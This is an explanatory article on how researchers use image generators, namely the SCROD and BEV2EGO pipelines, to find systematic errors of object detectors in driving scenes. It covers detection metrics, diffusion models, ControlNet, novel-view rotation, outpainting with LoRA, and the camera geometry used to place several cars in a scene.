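# Finding systematic errors of object detectors with controlled image generation

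## What is a systematic error of an object detector, and why do real test images miss it?

An object detector is a computer-vision model that draws a box around each object it finds in an image and assigns the object a class, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence value. Automated vehicles use detectors to find other road users. Developers usually judge a detector by its average score on a large set of labelled photographs, but a detector with a good average can still fail almost every time on one narrow kind of scene. Since 2023, several research groups have used image generators to search for such scenes.

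Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) give an example in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*. They used SCROD, their chain of image-generating models, to make 16 pictures of a brown sports car driving in a forest on a bright morning, with the car turned by −20 degrees and the picture shrunk by a factor of 5.5. The settings were identical, but each picture was generated from different random noise. They then ran a widely used detector on the pictures. It labelled the car correctly in one picture, and in the other 15 it labelled it a boat, a bench, a bed or a train, or missed it altogether. Brown cars, sports cars and forest roads are all ordinary, but the detector fails on the combination at that angle and size.

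### What a detector returns and how it gets its score

The detector in this example is a Faster R-CNN, a common design that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. It comes with torchvision, the image library of the machine-learning framework PyTorch. According to PyTorch's *fasterrcnn_resnet50_fpn*, the model returns a set of boxes for each image, each with corner coordinates, a label and a score. The labels come from the fixed list of categories in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. That list also includes boat, bench, bed and train, which explains the odd answers. An object that fits no category well gets either a wrong label or no box.

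The default settings in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn* keep every box with a score above 0.05, up to 100 boxes per image, so anyone who uses the detector has to choose a stricter cut-off. They also rescale each image to a shorter side of roughly 800 pixels. If Boreiko and his co-authors kept that default, the code enlarged their shrunken picture again, and the network received a car that was more blurred than small. The effect of "size" in this example may therefore be partly due to lost detail.

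A detector tends to propose several boxes for one object, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. PyTorch's *nms* function repeatedly deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring box by more than a set threshold, which is 0.5 by default in the Faster R-CNN above. In crowded scenes, when one car hides most of another, the correct boxes for the two cars may overlap by more than the threshold, and the function then deletes a correct detection.

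The measure of overlap, here and in scoring, is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the true box of a car is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 4,000 / 6,000 ≈ 0.67. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box exceeds a chosen threshold. If the class is right, this box counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

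The standard summary score, mean average precision (mAP), builds on that rule. The evaluator lowers the confidence cut-off step by step and records precision, the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of true objects that the detector has found. *The Big Data Myth* (2023) describes the usual way to turn the resulting curve into one number. At each recall level from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, the evaluator takes the best precision available at that recall or higher. The mean of these values is the average precision. mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes and, on COCO, also over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The Faster R-CNN that failed on the brown sports car has an mAP of 37.0 on COCO's 2017 validation images, and torchvision's improved version reaches 46.7, so the example comes from a standard detector but not a strong one. Boreiko and his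 co-authors report comparable failures in the improved version.

### Random misses, systematic errors and adversarial perturbations

A systematic error of an object detector is a failure that recurs whenever certain describable conditions hold. Every detector also has isolated misses, which an engineer can do little with. For example, a detector may overlook a car when glare falls on its windscreen, then find the same kind of car in the next photograph.

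A systematic error of an object detector is a set of scene attributes on which that particular detector performs consistently badly (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024, *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*). An attribute is any property of the scene that the tester sets, such as colour, angle, size or background, and a subgroup is all the images that share one combination of attribute values. Another detector may have no trouble with the same subgroup. The definition extends one for classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) uses "error" to mean that the model has a high probability of failing on a subgroup of images, and "systematic" to mean that a large part of the subgroup shares something a person can name.

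The definition requires a subgroup that a person can name. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) points out that one can always build a group with an error rate of 100 per cent by putting all the failures in it, but one learns nothing from it. If the group is "brown sports cars at this angle in a forest", a developer knows which images to collect for retraining. The formal definition by Metzen and his co-authors also requires that the right answer be clear from the image, which excludes a car missed in total darkness.

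A systematic error differs from an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to an image's pixels, often too small to see, that an attacker computes to make a given model fail on that image. Such changes rarely arise by accident on a road and usually can't be described in words. A systematic error can occur without an attacker, for example when a certain type of car appears at a certain angle. The two kinds of test are still similar, and Metzen and colleagues call their method PromptAttack because it works like an adversarial attack on the description of the image rather than its pixels.

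Engineers in automated driving also speak of corner cases, which overlap with systematic errors but are not the same. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a corner case as an input that has almost no probability under the training data. They note that an older taxonomy lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, although the existing Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate exclusively in traffic jams. Under their definition, rarity depends on the data set and not on the detector's behavior, so a detector may handle a corner case well and fail on a common input.

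### How an average hides a subgroup

Gannamaneni and colleagues found a failure of the common sort in real driving images. They tested a Faster R-CNN on pedestrians from BDD100k, a large American set of driving images, after removing the smallest pedestrians. On average, the detector missed about 6 per cent of the remaining pedestrians. In the worst subgroup their search returned, which held 14 per cent of the pedestrians tested, it missed an estimated 22 per cent, after correction for errors in the automatic labels. If a seventh of the pedestrians can have nearly four times the average miss rate without anyone noticing it in the overall score, a failure in a much rarer subgroup is even less likely to show up there.

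For example, suppose a test set contains 10,000 cars, ten of them from one rare subgroup, and the detector finds 95 per cent of the other cars but none of those ten. Its recall on cars is then 94.9 per cent instead of 95. If the average precision for cars also fell by a tenth of a point, the mean over COCO's 80 categories would fall by about a thousandth of a point. Retraining the same model with a different random seed would probably change the score more.

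According to *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018), COCO reports average precision separately for small, medium and large objects, because 41 per cent of its objects are small and 24 per cent are large. It has no comparable figures for other attributes, such as colour or viewing angle, or for combinations of these with size.

Ranking detectors by mAP, which is an average, also does not settle which one has the fewest weak spots. Boreiko and colleagues (2024) compared five detectors on 1,200 generated street scenes with two cars each. YOLOv5x6 had the highest mAP on COCO, 54.1, but did worse on the generated scenes than torchvision's improved Faster R-CNN, whose COCO mAP was 46.7. I would not rely on the exact order, since YOLOv5x6 was trained on images of 1280 by 1280 pixels and the published example scenes are much smaller.

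### Why real images cannot fill the gap

Testers can sort real test images by subgroup and score each subgroup separately. This works when the subgroup is common and labelled, but rare combinations of attributes have too few images. Suppose one car in 50 is brown, one in 50 is a sports car, one in 20 stands at the relevant angle, one in 20 has the relevant size in the picture, and one in 10 is in a forest. If these properties are independent, one car in ten million has all of them. A tester who wants 16 examples would need about 160 million cars, and each further attribute would multiply that number again.

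The test images also have to be labelled. Ordinary data sets record where the cars are, but seldom their colour, type or angle. Even basic labels can be scarce. Boreiko and colleagues (2023) found outlines of individual objects for only about 8,000 images in BDD100k. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider labelling attributes by hand too slow and expensive for large sets, so they label them automatically with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. The quality of these labels varies a good deal. In their spot checks on BDD100k, CLIP recognised only an estimated 30 per cent of the pedestrians in bright clothing. They also searched only combinations of two attributes, while the brown sports car takes at least five to describe.

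Methods that look for weak subgroups in existing images face the same shortage. *SafeFix* (2025), a method for finding and repairing such weaknesses, flags an attribute value as a "rare-case bug" if few validation images have it and the model's accuracy on those images is well below its overall accuracy. With only three images, one lucky correct answer raises the accuracy by 33 percentage points, and with none, accuracy can't be computed. AdaVision, an earlier method by Gao and colleagues, avoids the limits of a fixed test set by retrieving photographs from a huge web collection, but a person has to guide the search and can't request the same car turned by another ten degrees.

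Metzen and colleagues give two reasons why a subgroup too rare to appear in a test set can still matter. First, models tend to fail on what was rare in training, because they learn shortcuts that work for common cases. A classifier that has learned to associate cows with pasture, for example, may misclassify a cow on a beach. Second, rarity can change after deployment, when a vehicle moves to a region where previously unusual weather or cars are common. However, a failure on a real image is certainly a real-world failure. Gannamaneni and his co-authors prefer real images for that reason, and warn that generated images may introduce their own biases.

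### Image generators, prompts and seeds

The generators in this work are mostly diffusion models. During training, a neural network learns to estimate random noise that has been added to real images. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. A text prompt, converted into numbers, guides every step towards an image that fits the words. Because the network has learned "brown", "sports car" and "forest" from many different pictures, it can often combine them in a scene that none of its training images contained.

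The seed is the number that fixes the random noise. The same prompt, seed and settings always give the same picture. Changing only the seed gives another picture of the same description, with different trees, light and other small details that the tester did not specify. Testers can therefore use several seeds to separate random misses from systematic errors. If a detector fails for only one seed, the cause is probably an accidental detail, but if it fails for 15 out of 16, the cause is more likely something the pictures have in common.

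In 2022, Wiles and colleagues used a text-to-image model to look for bugs in classifiers. Work on testing detectors with images whose attributes are controlled separately began at the University of Tübingen and the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, part of the German car supplier Robert Bosch. Jan Hendrik Metzen of Bosch, Matthias Hein of Tübingen and Valentyn Boreiko, who belonged to both, wrote the two papers on detectors, published in 2023 and 2024. Metzen and Boreiko also worked on PromptAttack. Others have since searched for rare failures in driving. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), for example, steers a diffusion model towards images that cause detection errors.

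Automated driving is the usual setting for these tests, partly because missing a car or pedestrian can be fatal. Another reason is that engineers argue for a system's safety by defining its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, and showing that it works throughout that domain. Gannamaneni and his co-authors cite ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, as one of several documents that stress the need for complete data, mostly with respect to such a domain. In the tests described here, the domain becomes a list of attributes and values, and each combination is a subgroup to check. Automated driving is also a practical choice because image generators have been trained on many images of cars and draw them well.

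However, text-to-image models do not reliably follow their prompts. Boreiko and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open diffusion model, for a blue sports car on a grey background, rotated by 50 degrees and in the centre of the image. Across four seeds, the angle was inconsistent and not generally correct, the model cropped the car, and in one picture it mixed up the colours of the car and background. A tester cannot use such pictures to find out whether a detector fails at 50 degrees, because the car may be at a different angle. The SCROD pipeline therefore relies only partly on the prompt and sets type, colour, angle, size and background in separate steps.

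## How does the SCROD pipeline set an object's type, colour, angle, size and background?

SCROD stands for Segment, Control, Rotate, Outpaint, Detect. In the first four steps, separate models set the properties of the car and its surroundings one at a time, and in the last step the tester runs the detector on the resulting image. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen built the pipeline because when they asked a single text-to-image model for a blue sports car at 50 degrees, they had little control over the result.

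### Why one prompt is not enough

The colours in that test are mixed up because of a failure of attribute binding, the matching of each adjective in a prompt to the right noun. Boreiko and colleagues (2023) call such failures a well-known problem and consider prompts an unreliable way to set the colours of an object and its background.

Liu, Wu and colleagues argue in *Zero-1-to-3* (2023) that the problem with angles comes from the training images. Photographs from the internet show most kinds of object from most sides, but the model isn't told which pictures differ by a turn of, say, 50 degrees. People also tend to photograph things from certain sides. When the team gave DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2 the prompt "a chair", most of the generated chairs faced forward. A longer prompt is unlikely to help, since captions hardly ever give an angle in degrees.

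A graphics engine with hand-made 3D models would give exact angles, but Boreiko and his co-authors consider that too much work to scale up. SCROD starts from an ordinary photograph instead:

| Step | Input | Output | What it sets | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | Photograph of a car from the side | The car without its background | Type | 4 s |
| Control | Edges of the cut-out car and a prompt with a colour | A new car of the same shape | Colour | 20 s |
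| Rotate | The new car, cut out again, and an angle | The car from that angle, enlarged | Angle | 2 s, plus 19 s for enlarging |
| Resize and move | The rotated car, a scale factor and a position | The car at its place on a blank canvas | Size and position | No model needed |
| Outpaint | The placed car and a prompt | A complete street scene | Background | 5 s |

The times are for one picture at a time on an A100, an Nvidia processor for data centres. They add up to 50 seconds, or about 54 with the second cut-out, but a tester need not repeat every step for each picture. Once a car has the right colour and angle, another background takes 5 seconds.

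### Segment: cutting out the car

The published example begins with a photograph of a black sports car. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) finds the pixels that belong to the car, and the pipeline deletes the rest. The choice of photograph sets the car type, so a tester who wants an SUV starts with a photograph of one. All the photographs show the car from the same side, so that 0 degrees is the same viewing angle for every type.

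SAM has three parts, according to *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024). An image encoder turns the photograph into numbers, a prompt encoder does the same for a hint about which object the user wants, and a small decoder combines the two into a mask, which marks each pixel as inside or outside the object. The hint can be a point, a box, a rough mask or text. The image encoder has to run only once per photograph, as *Zero-Shot Segmentation of Eye Features Using the Segment Anything Model (SAM)* (2023) points out, so trying another hint takes little extra computation.

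SAM can cut out cars without special training because its training set is so large. *Segment Anything* (2023) reports over a billion masks on 11 million images, 400 times as many masks as any earlier set. People could not have drawn that many by hand, so annotators first corrected masks made by an early SAM, and the developers retrained the model on the corrected masks. In the last stage, SAM produced masks by itself from a grid of 32 by 32 points on each image.

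This step involves no random noise, so it gives the same cut-out every time. SAM can still make mistakes, which carry over into the later steps. If the mask leaves out a wing mirror, the edge map will too. The results also depend on the choice of photograph. With only one photograph per type, "sports car" means one particular sports car, and an error may be due to its body shape.

### Control: changing the colour but not the shape

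SCROD changes the car's colour by generating a new car from the edges of the original. A Canny edge detector marks the pixels where brightness changes sharply, which leaves thin lines for the roof, windows, wheels and doors but removes the colour. ControlNet, an add-on to Stable Diffusion, then generates a new car along these lines from a prompt such as "new green sports car", and SAM cuts it out. Boreiko and colleagues note that the prompt could also set other surface properties, such as whether the car is dirty.

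This largely avoids the attribute-binding problem. The prompt names only one object and one colour, so there is no second colour to swap. If the background turns green too, SAM removes it.

Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, designed ControlNet to give a finished generator a new kind of input, such as an edge map, without damaging it. If they had retrained the whole generator on a comparatively small set of examples, it might have lost much of what it had learned from billions of images. They therefore freeze the generator and train a copy of part of it. Suppose one block of the frozen network turns an input x into an output y:

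y = F(x; Θ)

Θ stands for the weights of the block. With ControlNet, the output becomes

y_c = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c))

Here c is the encoded edge map and Θ_c are the weights of the trainable copy. Z₁ and Z₂ are "zero convolutions", small layers that multiply their input by weights and add a constant, with the weights and the constant all starting at zero. The edge map enters the copy through Z₁, and the copy's output returns to the main network through Z₂. Before training, Z₂ outputs zero for any input, so y_c = y and the generator works exactly as it would without the copy. Training can still move the weights of Z₂ away from zero, because the size of a weight's update depends on the layer's input, which is not zero. After the first update, Z₂ passes on a little of the copy's output, and training can start to change Z₁ too.

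In Stable Diffusion, the copy covers 13 of the network's 25 blocks. Training takes about 23 per cent more memory and 34 per cent more time per step than training Stable Diffusion without ControlNet. Zhang and his co-authors replaced half of the training prompts with empty text so that the model learned to rely on the edges. It starts to follow them quite suddenly, usually within 10,000 steps. When they gave the connecting layers ordinary random starting weights instead of zeros, the results fell to about the level of a much simpler add-on, which suggests that the zeros protect the copy. *Text2Thermal* (2026) uses the same design to generate thermal images.

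ControlNet does not follow its input perfectly. Zhang and colleagues generated images from segmentation maps, which label the kind of object at each pixel of a scene, and ran a segmentation model on the images to recover the maps. The recovered maps had an IoU of 0.35 with the originals, compared with 0.58 on real photographs. Errors by the segmentation model may explain part of the gap, and the edges of a single car are probably easier to follow than the map of a whole scene. A tester should still expect small deviations from the original shape. The seed determines the exact shade of green, the gloss and the reflections.

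ControlNet also needs training examples that pair each image with its control input. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) see this as a serious limit for testing, because testers want to reach cases that no data set covers. This requirement matters little for edge maps, which a program can compute from any photograph, but it matters for inputs that people have to label by hand.

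### Rotate: a new angle from a single view

Zero-1-to-3 takes one picture of an object and a change of viewpoint, and generates a picture of the object from the new viewpoint without needing a 3D model of it. Liu and colleagues made it by retraining a version of Stable Diffusion on Objaverse, an open collection of more than 800,000 3D models. They rendered each model from 12 random directions on a white background, which produced about 10 million images. Because they placed the virtual camera themselves, they knew the exact change of viewpoint between any two pictures of an object. Photographs from the internet don't come with this information.

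The network receives this change as four numbers:

(Δθ, sin Δφ, cos Δφ, Δr)

Δθ is the change in the camera's vertical angle, Δφ is its turn around the object, and Δr is its change in distance. The turn is given as a sine and a cosine so that nearly identical turns, such as 1 and 359 degrees, have nearly identical values even though the angles are far apart as numbers. SCROD's published examples vary only Δφ.

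CLIP compresses the original picture into 768 numbers, which the network combines with the four viewpoint numbers and uses as a general description of the object. The network also receives the picture itself alongside the noisy image at every step. This helps preserve details such as wheel design.

*Fixing the Perspective* (2024) finds a weakness in how the network uses the compressed description. The description passes through cross-attention layers, which normally let each part of the image draw on different information. In Zero-1-to-3, these layers only apply a linear transformation, probably because there is just one vector to attend to and it gets the full weight everywhere. Every part of the image then receives the viewpoint in the same form, which may make the rotation less precise.

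Liu and his co-authors tested the accuracy of Zero-1-to-3's views on scanned household objects. They report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 18.4 decibels, compared with 8.9 for the best of the other methods. These ratios correspond to typical pixel errors of about 12 and 36 per cent of the brightness range. Zero-1-to-3 was much more accurate than the other methods, but less exact than a graphics engine. Boreiko and his co-authors do not measure how closely their cars match the requested angle.

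This step does not control everything about the car, mainly the parts that the photograph does not show. If the photograph shows the car from the side, a 90-degree turn means the generated image must show the front or rear, and the photograph contains almost no information about either. The model generates a plausible version, and Liu and his co-authors show that its shape and appearance vary between samples.

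The views are also small, because Liu and his co-authors trained the model on images of 256 by 256 pixels so that they could process more images at once. SCROD therefore enlarges each view with Stable Diffusion's x4 upscaler, which turns a side of 256 pixels into 1,024. Upscaling takes 19 of the 21 seconds of this step. The upscaler is also a diffusion model, so it generates the extra detail.

The pipeline has to rotate the object before adding the background, because Zero-1-to-3 describes the camera only by its vertical angle, horizontal angle and distance. *ZeroNVS* (2023) explains that these three values are enough for single, centred objects without a background, but not for ordinary photographs, in which the camera can also shift or tilt.

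### Resizing and moving

The pipeline shrinks the car and moves it across the canvas using simple arithmetic, with no randomness. It also records which pixels belong to the car, so the tester gets the true bounding box without any labelling.

"Size" has two meanings in the SCROD paper. In the workflow description, the pipeline shrinks the car before adding the background, so the car takes up less of the scene, as a distant car would. According to the captions of the published errors, Boreiko and his co-authors shrink the whole image just before running the detector. The car still takes up the same share of the image, but the image has fewer pixels, as if it came from a lower-resolution camera. The factor of 5.5 for the brown sports car describes this second kind of shrinking, not the car's distance.

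### Outpaint: adding a street without changing the car

Most of the SCROD experiments place the car on a plain background in one of 11 colours, so the detector cannot use the surroundings as a clue. For realistic scenes, the pipeline uses outpainting, which generates the surroundings of an object that stays fixed. The outpainting model is based on the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which fills in missing parts of a picture. For outpainting, the missing part is everything except the car.

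The inpainting model tends to over-generate, continuing the car beyond its outline. In the published example, it turns the sedan into a larger object when given the prompt "sedan is driving on snowy street". This invalidates the test, because the true box no longer fits and the vehicle may no longer be a sedan, so a detector that returned "truck" might be right. Inpainting models probably do this because they often had to complete partly missing objects in training.

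To stop the model from extending objects past their edges, Boreiko and colleagues retrained it on 19,721 samples from COCO and BDD100k. They kept only the pixels of labelled objects in each photograph, such as cars, buses and people, and trained the model to restore the rest from these pixels and an automatically generated caption. The road or sky in the original photograph begins where the car ends, so the model gets a worse training score whenever it extends the car. Training ran for 15,000 steps of eight samples each, or about six passes through the data.

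They also left out some of the objects at random to make the inputs more varied, provided that the remaining objects covered at least a tenth of the image. As a result, the model learns to restore vehicles missing from the input. It may add other cars to a background, and the tester has to distinguish these from the car under test.

Retraining all the weights on so few images could again have damaged the model. Boreiko and his co-authors used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes a model by training far fewer weights. Each layer of a network multiplies its input x by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

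y = Wx + BAx

Suppose W has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, or about 1.64 million weights. The SCROD model uses a rank of 32, so A has 32 rows and 1,280 columns, and B has 1,280 rows and 32 columns. Together they have 81,920 weights, or 5 per cent of the number in W. For GPT-3, a much larger language model, LoRA reduced the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000, according to *LoRA* (2021).

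*BaLoRA* (2026) notes that B usually starts at zero, so training begins with the unchanged model, as it does with ControlNet. The paper also notes that the developer can add BA to W after training, so the finished model runs as fast as the original. LoRA suits this step because the inpainting model needs no new input. The model already accepts a partial picture and a prompt, so training only has to change how it treats the edge of the car.

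With the same seed and prompt, the retrained model kept the sedan's outline. It also added shadows and reflections that fit the car, which a tester would not get by pasting the car into an existing photograph.

The 2023 paper supports this only with example pictures. In a later comparison of four outpainting methods on 120 generated scenes, Boreiko and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA was the worst at preserving the pixels inside the car's outline. The plain inpainting model preserved them well but made the cars larger. Their LoRA model had only about 5,400 training images, so the original may do somewhat better. If outpainting alters the car, it can undo some of what the earlier steps set. LoRA also had no control over the road, and some cars ended up on trees or the sea.

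In the 2023 paper's tests with generated backgrounds, Boreiko and his co-authors use 16 seeds to vary the surroundings but keep the same car in every picture. If Zero-1-to-3 happened to draw that car oddly, the detector might fail on all 16 pictures, even if it would recognise most other cars with the same attributes. With plain backgrounds, they use the 16 seeds for the rotation step instead, so each picture contains a slightly different car. A failure on all 16 is then better evidence that the detector has trouble with that kind of car, though it doesn't show how the detector performs on street scenes.

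### The limits of SCROD

The quality of the models in the pipeline limits how well SCROD can control the object and background. Each step passes an ordinary image to the next, so a tester can replace one model and keep the others. BEV2EGO, a 2024 pipeline by the same authors, replaces Zero-1-to-3 with its successor Zero123-XL, which was built using a collection of over 10 million 3D objects.

SCROD also searches by brute force, with no way of choosing promising combinations of attributes. The paper leaves a more efficient search to future work. For example, BEV2EGO's attribute list has five car types, 11 colours and 19 angles, which make 1,045 combinations. With 16 seeds per combination and 21 seconds for each rotation and enlargement, a single A100 would need about four days, not counting any changes of size or background.

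SCROD generates only one car per picture, and Boreiko and colleagues (2024) describe it as limited to centred objects, although the workflow includes a step for moving the car. A car off to one side appears at a different angle than the same car straight ahead, and SCROD does not correct for this. With only one car in the picture, a tester also can't check what happens when one car partly hides another, which is common in traffic.

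## How does BEV2EGO turn a plan from above into a street scene with several cars?

BEV2EGO, the 2024 successor to SCROD, starts with a plan of a crossroads seen from above, known as a bird's-eye view (BEV). The tester places cars on the plan, and the pipeline generates the scene from the position of a camera on the road, the egocentric or "EGO" view. The cars come from SCROD's earlier steps, which change the colour and angle of a car in a photograph. BEV2EGO adds the geometry needed to put several cars in one street.

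In the SCROD paper, Boreiko and colleagues wrote that no existing generator could reliably control location together with scale, orientation, colour, type and background. In a scene with several cars, location also affects the other attributes. A car farther away must look smaller, a car off to the right shows a different side, and a near car hides part of the one behind it. All the cars must also stand on the road. A graphics engine would compute this from 3D models, but BEV2EGO has only flat pictures of the cars.

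The plan leaves out some of the information needed for a street image. Swerdlow (2024), who presents BEVGen, another generator of street images from plans, considers a plan a natural way to describe traffic because it is concise, but points out that occlusions and relative heights have to be inferred from it. BEV2EGO calculates the positions with standard camera geometry and uses simple rules for what the geometry can't supply without a 3D model.

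### From a point on the plan to a point in the image

The calculation uses a camera matrix, which converts a position in the world into a position in the image:

P = K(R | −RC)

C is the position of the camera, and R is a rotation that describes which way it points. Together, (R | −RC) gives the position of a point relative to the camera. It subtracts the camera's position from the point's and turns the axes so that one of them runs along the line of sight. K describes the camera itself, mainly its focal length f and the centre of its image. Suppose that a point is x units to the right of the camera, y units below it and z units ahead. After multiplying by K and dividing by the distance z, we get its place in the image:

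horizontal position = c_x + f·x/z

vertical position = c_y + f·y/z

Here c_x and c_y are the coordinates of the image centre. For example, a camera might be 1.5 metres above a flat road, with a focal length of 500 pixels and an image of 512 by 512 pixels. A point on the road 2 metres to the right and 10 metres ahead then appears 100 pixels to the right of the centre and 75 pixels below it. If the point is 20 metres ahead, both distances halve, to 50 and 37.5 pixels. Points farther away appear closer to the horizon, which is halfway up this image.

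In BEV2EGO, the plan shows two crossing roads, each 400 units long and 100 wide. For the street view, the camera is above the centre line of one road, some distance back from the crossing. Boreiko and his co-authors chose a crossroads because it allows different driving situations, but they note that the method would work with other road types. The plan is flat, so the calculation only works for level ground and can't place a car on a hill or on a road that dips out of sight.

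### Making cars smaller with distance

With a 3D model, the pipeline could apply P to every point on the car's body. Without one, it scales the whole picture of the car according to its distance from the camera:

h(ẑ) = h₀·f / max(1, ẑ)

In this formula, h₀ is the original height of the object and ẑ is its distance. The maximum in the denominator keeps the computed height from growing without limit when a car is very close. With the example camera, a car 1.5 metres tall would be 75 pixels high at 10 metres and 37.5 pixels high at 20 metres. Its width also halves, so the detector has a quarter as many pixels of the car.

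This rule is exact for a flat board that faces the camera, but a car has depth. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long points straight away from the camera, with its middle 10 metres away. Its near end is 7.75 metres away and its far end 12.25, so the near end should be drawn at a scale about 58 per cent larger than the far end. At 40 metres, the difference is only about 12 per cent. Scaling the whole picture doesn't change these proportions, so a nearby car may have the perspective of a distant one. The error is largest for nearby cars, which a driver most needs to notice but which are also the easiest to detect because of their size.

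BEV2EGO also rescales each car by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. This varies the cars' heights but weakens the link between size and distance. With a factor of 0.8, a car placed 20 metres away appears as small as an unscaled one 25 metres away. A person may see it as a smaller car or as out of proportion.

The tester can reduce the resolution of the finished image by a factor of 1 to 4. Boreiko and his co-authors include this setting because a sensor may deliver a coarser image than usual. Their published examples have sides of 512, 256 and 170 pixels, and the largest reduction would leave 128. Resolution is set separately from the car's size in the scene, so a tester can check whether a detector fails because the car is far away or because the whole image is coarse.

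### Showing the correct side of each car

The side of a car that faces the camera depends on how the car is turned and where it stands. For example, if two cars point in the same direction, but one is 20 degrees to the left of the camera's line of sight and the other is 20 degrees to the right, their viewing angles differ by 40 degrees.

BEV2EGO corrects for this before it rotates the car. With both angles measured in the same direction, the correction is a sum:

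viewing angle = the car's own rotation + its angle from the line of sight

Suppose a car is 10 metres ahead of the camera and 10 metres to the right, which puts it 45 degrees off the direction the camera points. At a rotation of 0 degrees, the car is side-on to that direction. If the car rotates by 45 degrees, its length lies along the line from the camera to the car, so only its front or rear is visible. This is a viewing angle of 90 degrees.

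Zero123-XL, the model that rotates the car, generates every view as if the camera pointed straight at the object. If a car is rotated by 45 degrees and stands 45 degrees off the camera's axis, BEV2EGO must therefore add the two angles and give Zero123-XL 90 degrees. With only 45, the model would show the car from one corner, which is how an unrotated car would look at that position. The tester would then have recorded a rotation of 45 degrees for a car that appears unrotated. If the car were rotated by 45 degrees in the opposite direction, the two angles would cancel out and it would appear exactly from the side.

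The correction matters for less extreme positions too. A car 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side is about 11 degrees off the line of sight. BEV2EGO varies the rotation in 10-degree steps, so without the correction it would assign many cars to the wrong step. A car's own rotation is also not enough to describe an error, because two cars with the same rotation can appear from quite different angles if their positions differ. A tester who wants to know which views cause errors should therefore group the failures by viewing angle.

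Choosing the correct side still leaves a smaller error near the edges of the image. An ordinary camera projects the scene onto a flat surface, which stretches objects that are off-centre. At the left or right edge of the example camera's image, about 27 degrees off the line of sight, a car should be about 12 per cent wider relative to its height than in a centred view. Turning the car does not reproduce this stretch. The difference is probably too small to confuse a detector in most scenes, but it grows quickly with wide-angle cameras.

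### Estimating how far the camera looks down on a car

Zero123-XL also needs a vertical viewing angle. BEV2EGO estimates it from the car's distance with an arctangent and limits it to between 5 and 15 degrees, a rule Boreiko and his co-authors call a heuristic.

On a flat road, the exact angle at which a camera looks down on a car follows from the car's distance and the camera's height above the middle of the car. A camera 1.5 metres above the road is about 0.8 metres higher than the middle of an ordinary car, so it looks down at 4.6 degrees on a car 10 metres away and at only 0.9 degrees on one 50 metres away. BEV2EGO never uses an angle below 5 degrees, so a distant car would show more of its roof and bonnet than such a camera would see. Its upper limit of 15 degrees would, at 10 metres, require a camera about 3.4 metres above the road, which is higher than most car roofs.

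These angles can be right for a higher camera, but then the road must also appear from that height. If the road and the car are shown from different vertical angles, the car may seem to tilt or float. The original photograph can add to the error because Zero123-XL takes a change of viewpoint as its input. If the photographer stood slightly above the car, the photograph already includes part of the requested angle.

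A difference of a few degrees is unlikely to make an SUV look like something else. However, an error that appears only at certain distances is a problem for this kind of test because it recurs in every picture with the same settings. If a detector fails on all of these pictures, it might have trouble with distant cars in general, or only with distant cars seen from slightly too high. Using more seeds would not show which explanation is right.

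### Placing a second car so that one hides the other

BEV2EGO places the first car at random and then places the second in relation to it, because cars placed independently would often be far apart and few scenes would test occlusion. The second car's angle is within 20 degrees of the first car's, with random flips so that the cars don't always face the same way. Its position differs from the first car's by 15 to 45 units.

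Suppose both cars are 40 units long and side-on to the camera, with the front car 100 units away and the rear one 130. If the rear car is 15 units farther to the right, the front car covers about 78 per cent of its width. At 45 units, it covers only about 2 per cent. Offsets in this range can produce anything from a mostly hidden car to two cars that barely overlap in the image. The pipeline has each car's distance, so it can put the nearer one on top.

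The other settings for the two-car scenes come from fixed lists:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Car type | Sedan, sports car, smart car, coupe, SUV |
| Colour | 11 colours |
| Car's own rotation | −90 to 90 degrees, in steps of 10 |
| Position on the road running across the view | Up to 100 units to either side of the crossing's centre |
| Position on the road running away from the camera | Up to 30 units to either side of the centre line |
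| Random height factor | 0.8 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1 |
| Background | Forest, beach, city, snowy street, highway, near a lake |
| Reduction in resolution | 1 to 4, in steps of 0.5 |

Boreiko and his co-authors drew 1,200 scenes from these lists and used nine seeds for each, making 10,800 images. On the road running away from the camera, which is 100 units wide, the 30-unit limit keeps the first car's centre at least 20 units from the edge.

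BEV2EGO also generates scenes with three larger cars, two driving one behind the other in the same lane and the third driving the other way in another lane. This is closer to ordinary traffic than two cars at random angles, some of which would be driving almost sideways. Random angles are more useful for finding weak spots, but an error at an angle that rarely occurs on that part of a road is less urgent.

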